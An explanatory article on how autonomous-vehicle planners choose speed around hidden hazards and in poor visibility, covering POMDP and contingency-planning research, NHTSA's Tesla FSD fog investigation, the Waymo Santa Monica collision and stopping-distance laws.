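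*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the question of how safety filters' guarantees combine with uncertain perception "a critical open challenge". The review describes a filter by Yun and Azizan that widens its safety margin when the perception system is less certain. The vehicle can then avoid driving slowly in clear conditions, but the margin will be too small if the perception system underestimates its uncertainty. Lee's detector would have caused this problem, because its confidence scores looked normal even when it was failing.

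## Planning for what the car will see next

In the hill-crest experiment, the best planner slowed early because it accounted for how far the car would be able to see later. A car's speed and position also affect what it will detect, so a planner can choose them partly to gain information. The Qualcomm planner, RA-QMDP, cannot do this because it assumes the true state of the road will be fully observable after the car's next action, whatever that action is.

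### What QMDP leaves out

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an object is hidden ahead, and the car has one second before it must commit to keeping its speed or slowing down. As in the earlier example, the loss from keeping speed is 0 if the road is clear and 100 if the object is there, and the loss from slowing down is 10 or 20, respectively. During that second, the car can hold its speed, which adds no loss and reveals nothing, or ease off, which adds a loss of 2 and brings the hidden spot into view.

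If the car must choose before it can see whether the object is there, keeping its speed is the better choice, with an average loss of 10 points. If it could see first, it would slow down only when the object is there, and the average loss would be 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. The difference of 8 points is the value of information. Easing off to get that information adds 2 points of loss, for an average total of 4, which is much better than 10.

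QMDP makes the wrong choice here because it assumes that the car will know in a second whether there is a hazard, whichever action it takes. It therefore gives holding speed a loss of 2 and easing off a loss of 4, so the car holds its speed. The car learns nothing by doing this and then faces the original choice, with an average loss of 10.

Information has value only if it might change what the car does. In this example, easing off to look is worthwhile if the probability of an object is between 2.5% and 80%. Below that range the car will almost certainly keep its speed anyway, and above it the car will almost certainly slow down. At a probability of 0.00009, calculated earlier for a van on a motorway, even perfect information would be worth less than 0.01 points. For a planner that compares average losses, QMDP's failure to account for the value of looking therefore matters more beside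 a parked van on a shopping street than on an empty motorway.

### The cost of a full solution

A full POMDP solution avoids this mistake by planning a response to each possible sensor reading. The Qualcomm planner chooses among five actions at each of 15 decisions, which gives about 30 billion sequences of actions. If each action can lead to two readings, "object detected" and "nothing detected", there are 10¹⁵ sequences of actions and readings, about 33,000 times as many.

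If the hazard is a single stationary van and the detector makes no false detections, the car has nothing more to learn once it has detected the van. Any sequence of 15 actions then has only 16 possible outcomes, because the car either detects the van after one of the 15 actions or doesn't detect it at all. But on a street with ten parked vans, each of which might or might not reveal a pedestrian at any moment, there are 1,024 possible readings after every action.

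*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, lists the usual ways of making driving problems small enough to solve, including planning only a short time ahead, considering few actions, and treating some parts of the state as known. With a short horizon, the planner can again fail to account for what the car will see next. If a car travelling at 10 m/s plans three seconds ahead and the corner is 40 metres away, the view opens only after the plan ends, so the planner's calculations include no benefit from arriving slowly.

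Another approach is to reward the planner directly for gaining information. The doctoral thesis *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments* (Tas, 2023) adds information rewards to a sampling-based POMDP planner. These rewards steer the planner's limited number of samples towards more useful actions. If the designer sets them too high, the car will slow down to resolve uncertainty that doesn't affect how it should drive.

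### Corners, parked vans and fog

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) defends QMDP on the grounds that a car gathers information naturally as it drives towards its goal. In the paper's experiments, QMDP was enough to make the planner robust to uncertainty about the state.

The argument is reasonable for a corner or a parked van, because the car will eventually see behind it, but that may happen too late for the car to stop. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre beyond the far end of a parked van and half a metre in from its side, and the car's sensor passes two metres from the van. By similar triangles, the pedestrian comes into view when the sensor is five metres short of the pedestrian. With a response time of 0.25 seconds and emergency braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop within that distance if it is travelling at up to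 26 km/h. If the car passes one metre farther from the van, the pedestrian comes into view at seven metres, and the car can stop from up to 32 km/h.

After passing the van, the car can detect what was behind it and speed up again. Driving the last 20 metres at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s adds two seconds to the trip.

In fog, the edge of view moves with the car, so there is always an unknown stretch of road beyond it. The car cannot see farther by steering sideways or even by stopping. Slowing from 105 to 75 km/h adds about 14 seconds to every kilometre until the fog clears. QMDP does not represent this well either. At each decision, it assumes the car will slow only briefly, then either deal with the object or speed up on a road known to be clear. Half a second later there is a new unknown stretch, and the planner makes the same assumption again.

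### Driving slowly to detect more

Although slowing down in fog does not extend the sensor range, it gives the sensors more time on each stretch of road. Suppose that the car processes 10 frames a second and has a 10% chance of detecting a stopped van in each frame. Between 80 and 60 metres from the van, a car travelling at 29 m/s gets about seven frames, and one travelling at 20 m/s gets ten. If the frames are independent, the chances of at least one detection are:

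| Speed | Frames between 80 m and 60 m | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 29 m/s (104 km/h) | 6.9 | 52% |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 | 65% |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 13.3 | 75% |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 20 | 88% |

The slower car can also use later detections. At 29 m/s, the car needs about 60 metres for an emergency stop, so a detection at 50 metres is too late to prevent a crash. At 20 m/s it needs only 30 metres, which gives it another 15 frames to detect the van. Even if the detection probability stays at 10% per frame as the car approaches, the chance of detecting the van in time is 93% at 20 m/s, compared with 52% at 29 m/s. Of this 41-percentage-point gain, 13 points come from the extra frames in the first 20 metres and the rest from the shorter stopping distance.

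Both benefits shrink if the detector tends to miss the same van repeatedly. If half the vans are easy to detect (19% per frame) and half are hard (1% per frame), as in the earlier mixture, the chance of detecting the van in time is 42% at 29 m/s and 61% at 20 m/s. A planner that assumed independent frames would overestimate how much slowing down improves safety.

### Slowing down to look

Active perception means planning movements to see more. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, published in 2021, applies it to driving by modelling the problem as a game between the car and a hidden road user that tries to hit it. The hidden road user always knows where the car is, but the car can respond only after the road user comes into view.

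The car may enter a place that a hidden road user could reach if it could still evade the road user when they appeared. The planner therefore checks, for each point on a proposed path, whether a hidden road user could already be too close to avoid when the car first detects them. Because this check takes the car's future reactions into account, it permits faster driving than ordinary reachable sets, which keep the car out of every place a hidden road user could reach.

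The clearest example is overtaking a truck on a two-way road in the simulator CARLA. The car starts 10 metres behind the truck, with both travelling at 12 m/s. It first slows down to widen the gap and see more of the oncoming lane. It then moves into that lane and holds its speed, so it can still return behind the truck if another vehicle appears. Once it can see enough of the road ahead, it accelerates and passes the truck. In another run, an oncoming vehicle appeared earlier, and the car abandoned the attempt and returned to its lane. A planner that avoided the entire reachable set stayed behind the truck.

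Dropping back lets the car see further past the truck. If the truck is 2.5 metres wide and the centre of the oncoming lane is 3.5 metres to the side, a sensor 10 metres directly behind the truck can see 28 metres along the centre of that lane, and a sensor 20 metres behind can see 56 metres. If the car stays 10 metres behind but moves one metre towards the oncoming lane, the sensor can see 100 metres.

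The planner maximises progress over the next 7.5 seconds, with no separate reward for gathering information. Slowing down increases that progress because it gives the car a better view, which makes overtaking possible. A horizon of one or two seconds would be too short to include this benefit.

The same method let the car approach a blind summit faster than the reachable-set planner did. The car also crossed safely at a T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks, where the reachable-set planner stopped and never crossed. But the simulation gave the car the exact state of every visible road user. If a real detector registers a vehicle a second after it comes into view, the car may no longer be able to make the evasive manoeuvre.

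### One shared start, then separate plans

Contingency planning prepares for new information but doesn't necessarily try to obtain it. Like Zhang and colleagues' branching planner for left turns, it plans one shared start followed by different actions depending on what the car sees, such as braking if it sees an object and driving on if it sees nothing.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a spot 60 metres ahead where there may be an object. A single plan that must be safe in either case has to stop the car before that spot, so the car starts braking at about 1.9 m/s² even if the road is probably clear. If the car will be able to see the spot in one second, a contingency planner can hold 15 m/s until then. The car then brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the object is there and drives on if it is not.

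The later the plans separate, the less room the car has to stop and the harder it may have to brake. If the time at which they separate, called the branching time, is two seconds, the car would have to brake at 3.8 m/s². If it is three seconds, the car would have to brake at 7.5 m/s².

The planner chooses the plans with the lowest value of

cost of the shared start + Σ pᵢ · (cost of continuation i)

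where pᵢ is the probability of the situation that continuation i is for. If the chance of an object is 10%, the discomfort of harder braking counts for a tenth of its full cost, and the shared start stays close to normal driving. At 90%, the car starts slowing almost as if the object were certain. As in Taş and Stiller's 2020 proposal, a separate condition can ensure that a safe continuation exists whatever the weights.

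*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) compared contingency planning with two simpler methods at a simulated T-junction, running each method 100 times. Two other vehicles were visible, but the planner did not know where they intended to go.

| Method | Average speed (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for every intention | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0% |
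| Contingency planning | 7.0 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0% |
| Likeliest intention only | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.9% |

Contingency planning was 19% faster than using one plan for every intention. It could delay braking until more information was available, but it then braked harder and stopped closer to the other vehicles. The paper gives the last collision rate as 3.94%, which cannot be a share of 100 whole runs, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

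Mustafa and colleagues fixed the branching time at 2.4 seconds. When they tried other values, earlier branching raised both the average speed and the risk. At 2.0 seconds or less, the planner sometimes found no plan that met its risk limit and used the least risky one available.

RA-QMDP resembles a contingency planner with a branching time of only half a second. A later branching time makes it more realistic to assume that the car will know by then whether an object is there, but the assumption may still be wrong. If the chance of an object is 10% and the car has a 65% chance of detecting it before the plans branch, seeing nothing reduces the probability only to 3.7%. The plan for "nothing seen" should allow for that remaining risk instead of treating the road as clear.

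Contingency planning also does not automatically favor movements that would reveal the hidden area sooner. If the branching time is the same whatever the car does, an earlier view does not improve a plan's score.

### Doubtful detections and the 50-metre test

In *Decision-theoretic MPC*, Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023) tested a planner based on the 2020 proposal for handling objects that might not exist. The planner weights its two continuations directly by the probability that the object exists, and its emergency-stop condition now allows for errors in the car's measured position, speed and braking.

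In one simulation, the car detected a possible vehicle 15 metres ahead, moving at 2 m/s, with a 50% probability that it was real. A conventional planner reacted as if the vehicle were certainly there. The new planner slowed the car more gently while keeping an emergency stop possible, both when the false detection disappeared after 0.3 seconds and when the uncertainty persisted. Taş and colleagues call this "passive information gathering", because the planner postpones its decision on the assumption that more information will arrive.

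The team also tested the planner on a real car at a T-junction. A human driver approached as if about to ignore the autonomous car's right of way, then braked at the last moment. The autonomous car slowed down until it was clear that the other car would yield. The other car sent its position and speed by radio, so these road tests did not involve a hidden vehicle or a missed detection.

Another simulation varied the sensor range at a junction surrounded by buildings. The car did not know about the junction in advance. With a longer range, it found the junction earlier and slowed more comfortably. But after the junction, its speed peaked at about the same place whatever the range, because buildings and a bend blocked the view. Taş and colleagues conclude that a range above 50 metres may not always help in urban driving.

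This result comes from one simulated junction, but stopping distances support it for towns. At 50 km/h, a car with a response time of 0.25 seconds needs about 28 metres to stop comfortably. At 105 km/h it needs 114 metres, so the result does not apply to motorways. Even in towns, a car may need a sensor with an advertised range of more than 50 metres. If the advertised range is the distance at which the sensor detects half of all vehicles, a longer-range sensor could detect vehicles at 30 metres more reliably.

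### An exploration plan and a fallback

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2025) proposed a contingency planner for hidden traffic at junctions. The planner computes two four-second trajectories, an exploration trajectory that favours progress and a more cautious fallback, and updates them ten times a second. The two trajectories share their first half second.

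The planner sets the speed limits using Park and colleagues' measure of how much hidden traffic could reach the car's route. The fallback allows less of this risk, so its speed limit falls sooner. Neither limit drops below a set minimum, so the fallback is not necessarily a plan to stop. The planner splits the calculation into smaller problems using a method called ADMM, solves them in turn, and adjusts the results until the shared parts agree.

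Zheng and colleagues tested their planner at a simulated junction with ten other vehicles, some of them hidden by buildings and traffic. The car had a target speed of 7 m/s and a sensor range of 30 metres, with perfect detection wherever its view was clear. They compared the planner with ST-RHC, which repeatedly optimises a trajectory over a short horizon, and Control-Tree, an earlier branching planner.

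| Planner | Crossing time (s) | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-RHC | 17.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 43 |
| Control-Tree | 16.4 | 3.5 | 0.003 | 261 |
| Exploration and fallback | 12.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 24 |

The new planner, Control-Tree and ST-RHC all avoided collisions, but a version of the new planner that ignored hidden traffic did collide. The new planner was 24% faster than Control-Tree and 30% faster than ST-RHC, and it did not need to slow the car almost to a halt. However, these figures come from one arrangement of traffic. In a further test with ten trials per setting, the crossing time was 12.5 seconds in every trial, so repeating the run adds little evidence about other junctions.

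Changing the length of the shared start from 0.3 to 2 seconds did not affect the crossing time either. Mustafa and colleagues found that the branching time mattered a great deal, but their continuations responded to different behaviours by other drivers. Here, the two trajectories differ mainly in how much hidden risk they allow, and the planner does not weight them by the probability that a hidden vehicle is present.

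The name "exploration" is also slightly misleading. The planner's cost function rewards staying in lane, keeping to the desired speed and moving smoothly, but has no term for seeing more of the junction, so any better view is a by-product of moving forward.

The real-world experiment used robots about 38 centimetres long on a one-tenth-scale model junction. The robot slowed from about 0.5 to 0.3 m/s as it approached, then accelerated once it could see the other roads. Planning took 27 milliseconds on average and 45 at most. A motion-capture system tracked all the robots to within millimetres, so the experiment tested planning and control but not how well on-board sensors detect hidden objects. For this experiment, the paper lists a lower risk threshold for the exploration trajectory than for the fallback, the reverse of the simulation. Unless this is a misprint, the exploration trajectory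 was the more cautious one.

*Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related planner from the same university. It extends the idea to several continuations, each with a different assumption about how fast hidden obstacles can move. The planner draws a circle around each risky place, with a radius that depends on how far an obstacle could travel before the robot arrives. A faster robot arrives sooner, so its circles are smaller. Smaller circles make sense when the robot is trying to pass before an obstacle emerges, but they do not account for the longer distance a faster robot needs to stop.

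### Learning what may be hidden

The planners above rely on formulas or assumed probabilities for hidden traffic. A learned planner could estimate the danger from patterns in driving data, such as vehicles slowing as they pass a parked bus. Zheng, Yang and colleagues suggest using learned risk estimates where their method is unreliable, particularly where pedestrians do not keep to lanes. They cite work by Jia and colleagues (2024), who combined learning with active perception.

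The planner would still need to check the probabilities it learned. Mustafa and colleagues warn that the probabilities from prediction models are often poor and that relying on them alone can cause collisions. Their planner therefore updates the probabilities as it observes other vehicles. At the T-junction, it averaged 7.0 m/s, compared with 6.6 m/s when it used the model's probabilities directly, with no collisions in either case.

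Hidden traffic is harder to learn to predict because the car may never observe it. Accuracy is also a poor test when hazards are rare. If one stretch of road in 10,000 contains a stopped van, a model that always predicts a clear road is right 99.99% of the time. To test how a learned planner chooses its speed, researchers would need to run it on the same stretch with and without a hidden object. They would measure the delay when the road is clear, and the braking and collisions when the object is there.

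## Crashes and investigations in poor visibility

Learned planners already choose speeds on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras and neural networks. It is partial automation, so a human driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD performs when poor visibility limits its cameras. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One of the Teslas struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury.

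### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect that the conditions were impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

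In 2024 the suspected defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, but by 2026 it was a failure to detect the problem and warn the driver. A supervised system can leave the choice of speed to the driver, but only if the driver learns of the problem early enough. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 105 km/h towards a bank of fog and must slow to 75 km/h before entering it. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs the warning about 130 metres before the fog begins. Even a driver who sees the fog can't tell how badly it is affecting the cameras.

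Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from these nine crashes, because only Tesla could know how far its cars have driven in fog or glare with FSD on. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, since limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented consistent identification of them. The cases therefore show how the system failed, but not whether it fails more often than a human driver in the same conditions.

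### Why the regulator wants a detection distance

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One of them, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), was for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear, well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. A planner needs these distances because they limit how fast the car can travel and still stop before reaching a hazard it detects. A planner that has only the clear-air distance will choose a clear-air speed even when visibility is poor.

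Suppose a car can detect a stopped van at 100 metres in clear air, but fog has cut that range to 40 metres. With a response time of 0.25 seconds and comfortable braking at 4 m/s², a planner that accounts for the fog can set a speed of 61 km/h. A planner that still uses the 100-metre range will set 98 km/h. When the van appears at 40 metres, the faster car will brake as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², and hit the van at about 53 km/h.

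The sensors may not report that their range has shrunk, and the planner will then treat an empty list of detections as strong evidence of a clear road. Greater risk aversion, whether through a variance penalty, CVaR or worst-case reachable sets, would not solve this, because the planner would guard against an object at 100 metres when an undetected object could be as close as 40.

The letter asks for a "maximum" distance without specifying a detection probability, so Tesla has considerable freedom in what it reports. On the illustrative fog curve used earlier, it could answer 78 metres or 42 metres, depending on the probability it chose. The letter does ask how dense the fog was for each figure, and it asks separately for the distance at which FSD can classify an object. The classification distance matters if the car waits to identify an object before braking.

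NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after the conditions first come into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and whether the car slows down. At 98 km/h, a car travels 54 metres during a two-second delay.

### A detector for bad visibility

To detect a loss of sensor range, a car needs another detector for fog and glare, which also makes mistakes. Tesla introduced what the regulator calls a degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the July letter, the regulator asks how often two versions of the system were right and wrong, and what threshold triggered them.

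Suppose 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving are in thick fog, and the detector notices 90 of the foggy minutes but raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear ones. It will produce 288 warnings, of which 198 are false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it might raise a false alarm in only 0.5% of clear minutes but notice only 70 of the foggy ones. False alarms would fall from 198 to about 50, but the foggy minutes without a warning would triple from 10 to 30.

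Tesla has made changes that could involve this trade-off. In 2024 it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla why. NHTSA has also asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking or slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases.

It has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. In fog, radar could have helped FSD track a moving vehicle ahead, but it would have helped less with a stopped one.

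### Tesla's position and FSD v15

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that its software could count photons directly and that this eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars. Using the raw camera signal might well help with glare, where ordinary image processing can wash out detail. Fog is a different problem because it scatters light before it reaches the camera.

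Tesla has been more confident in public. The July letter lists 15 statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. They include Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, and a claim that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Almost any car can drive in a whiteout if it goes slowly enough. With ten metres of sensor range and comfortable braking, a car would have to stay below 29 km/h to stop within the distance it can sense.

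Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. By then the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars, and an engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD v15. In the release notes, as translated in 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026), Tesla promises "more natural" speed control in bad weather and school zones and better detection of animals, debris and standing water, and claims a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla gives no baseline for the 25-fold figure.

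The notes give no speeds or detection distances either, so readers can't tell whether v15 drives more slowly in fog, or slowly enough. "Natural" presumably means closer to how a human drives. That would make the car more comfortable and easier for other drivers to predict, but a natural speed in fog may still be too fast to stop in time.

### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has also investigated whether Teslas make the opposite error, braking when they don't need to. In February 2022, it began looking into complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked suddenly at motorway speeds, for no apparent reason, while a driver-assistance function was on. It had received 354 such complaints in nine months. The investigation eventually covered about 695,000 cars, and NHTSA closed it in July 2026, the same month it sent Tesla the letter about fog and glare.

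Needless braking mainly endangers the traffic behind. If the driver behind copies the braking after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by that delay. When a car suddenly slows by 10 m/s, a one-second delay shortens the gap by 10 metres. A driver following one second behind at 29 m/s has a gap of only 29 metres, and looking at a phone for three seconds would use up all of it, because the gap would shrink by 30 metres.

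Better sensors can reduce both false braking and missed hazards, but with existing sensors, changing the detection threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Drivers will notice if a car brakes for shadows every week. They so rarely meet a stopped van in fog that they will hardly ever notice if the car has become slightly worse at detecting one. Complaints therefore push manufacturers toward a threshold that reduces false braking but usually misses more hazards.

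Slowing down for the fog itself avoids part of this conflict. A car that slows gently from 105 to 75 km/h as its sensor range shrinks is responding to a real condition, and it then has more time to confirm a faint detection before it has to brake hard.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The weather was clear and the road was dry, but other vehicles blocked the view. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

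The car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph in the same situation, and calls the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car used "appropriate caution" before the collision, which happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

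A simple calculation shows how much the speed mattered. For a car that brakes at a constant rate b over a distance s,

v_start² − v_impact² = 2bs

Using 17 and 6 mph, the left side is 289 − 36 = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car starting at √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped just as it reached the girl, so driving about 1 mph slower would have been enough to avoid the collision.

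This leaves out several things:

- Both speeds are approximate. If the car hit her at 5 mph, the starting speed for a stop would be 16.2 mph.
- Real braking builds up gradually, so the rate is not constant.
- A slower car covers less ground before its brakes take hold, which leaves it more distance for braking. With a response time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this raises the figure from 15.9 to 16.1 mph.
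- The girl was moving. A slower car would have arrived later, when she might already have been out of its path or more directly in it.

The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit, in a stretch where the limit was 25 mph. At 15 mph, the car in the calculation stops about 35 centimetres short of the girl, assuming braking at 8 m/s². The actual car may not have broken the lower limit, because it could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph within a few metres of leaving the zone. At 17 mph, it was also 8 mph below the 25 mph limit.

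### What a human comparison can settle

Waymo's comparison assumes that the human and the car start at the same speed, so the difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from how soon and how hard each brakes. If both brake at 8 m/s², the human in Waymo's model starts braking about a quarter of a second after the car does. Braking earlier would be an advantage for the car at any speed.

But a human driver might not have been going 17 mph. If the car's response time was 0.25 seconds, the girl came into view about five metres before the point of impact, and a human approaching at 13 mph would have stopped in time even if they reacted a quarter of a second later than the car. The same model driver does much worse than the Waymo when both approach at 17 mph, but would have done better than the Waymo by approaching at 13 mph, so the result depends on the speed assumed for the human.

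Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the benchmark should be a careful and competent driver who slows down because a child might appear. A child stepping out between vehicles outside a school in the morning is foreseeable. The probability that a child was present was much higher than on an ordinary street, and a planner should have raised its estimate before it detected anyone.

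Koopman applies the same reasoning to a collision six days earlier, in which a driverless Zoox car hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. A careful driver who had just seen somebody park might have expected the door to open, and slowed down or moved over.

Slowing down to pass stationary vehicles near a school adds little delay. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes four seconds longer. If a child ran out on one in every 10,000 such drives, and the lower speed always prevented the collision, the total delay would be about 11 hours per collision prevented. Waymo could reply that a car cannot crawl past every stationary vehicle, and the same policy on every street in the city, at all hours, would cause far more delay per collision prevented.

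Koopman also suggests in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the regulator, calls for Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the SUV. It might also show whether the car could have detected her earlier, for instance through the windows of the queued vehicles or as she got out.

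In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a new model of a careful, competent driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) sets out the method. The new model differs from the old one mainly in that it can reproduce how a human behaves in the run-up to a crash, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). It could answer Koopman's objection if Waymo started the simulation before the girl came into view and let the model choose its own speed. If the simulation starts at 17 mph with the girl already visible, the new model will have the same limitation as the old one.

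Both federal investigations were still open in June. The regulator asked Waymo how its cars choose their speed in school zones and how they detect groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public version of Waymo's reply. So no public evidence shows whether the car had slowed down because of the school or was doing 17 mph for some other reason.

### What the law requires

Many countries' laws have long held human drivers to a version of the stopping-distance rule. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires drivers to be able to stop "within [their] range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction". Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Michigan and several other American states impose a similar duty, known as the assured clear distance ahead. California's less specific basic speed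 law forbids any speed that is unreasonable given the weather, visibility and traffic, even if it is below the posted limit.

Germany goes further by setting a limit of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres. A driver who reacts in one second can stop from that speed within 50 metres by braking quite gently, at 2.7 m/s². On roads so narrow that oncoming traffic could be in danger, drivers must be able to stop within half the distance they can see, since the oncoming car needs the other half.

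These duties amount to the pessimistic policy described at the beginning. They do not depend on how likely an obstruction is, although the meaning of "foreseeable" in the Vienna Convention is open to dispute, as is that of "reasonable" in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Like that policy, they do not specify how hard the driver may plan to brake or, for an automated car, what probability of detecting an obstruction counts as being able to see it.

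UN Regulation 157 comes closer to a rule for automated vehicles. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads until they ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h. The regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed. The last column of the table below gives the deceleration needed to stop within that range after a half-second delay.

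| Maximum speed (km/h) | Minimum detection range (m) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 60 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 90 | 5.1 |
| 130 | 150 | 4.9 |

Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer declares the system's detection range. Because a car will not achieve that range in all conditions, the system must detect when the environment shortens it and compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The American regulator suspects that FSD lacks this ability, although FSD is a supervised system and Regulation 157 does not apply in the United States. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably" recognise a target but gives no probability, so manufacturers have much the same freedom as Tesla has in answering the American regulator's letter.

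Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a general standard with no formula. This is close to Koopman's test, and it would cover how fast a car approaches a school as well as how quickly it brakes. Somebody still has to decide what speed such a driver would choose, and how ordinary drivers behave is not a reliable guide.

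### How fast people drive in fog

Drivers slow down in fog, but often not by much. The US Federal Highway Administration puts the drop in average freeway speed in low visibility at 10 to 12%. A 12% drop from 105 km/h brings a driver to 92 km/h. A driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7.4 m/s², about the limit on dry asphalt, needs 70 metres to stop from that speed. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, this driver would hit a stationary van.

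That average doesn't show how many drivers are going too fast, because it combines light and dense fog. With 300 metres of visibility, 92 km/h can be safe. A proper comparison with an automated car would need speeds and visibility measured at the same place and time.

Misjudged speed is unlikely to be the main reason why people drive too fast in real fog. In *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* (1998), Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle found that people in a driving simulator thought they were going more slowly when the scene was foggy, and so drove faster. But their simulated fog reduced contrast equally at all distances, whereas real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. When Pretto and colleagues simulated fog that thickened with distance, in *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012), people overestimated their speed and drove more slowly. People who drive too fast in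 real fog may do so because they expect the road to be clear, as it almost always is.

An automated car that follows the law will often be slower than the traffic around it. With 60 metres of range and comfortable braking, it can drive at 75 km/h, which is 17 km/h slower than the other drivers in this example. If it matched their 92 km/h, it would need to brake at about 6.1 m/s² to stop for a van at the edge of its range, and it would hit the van if the road were too slippery to brake that hard.
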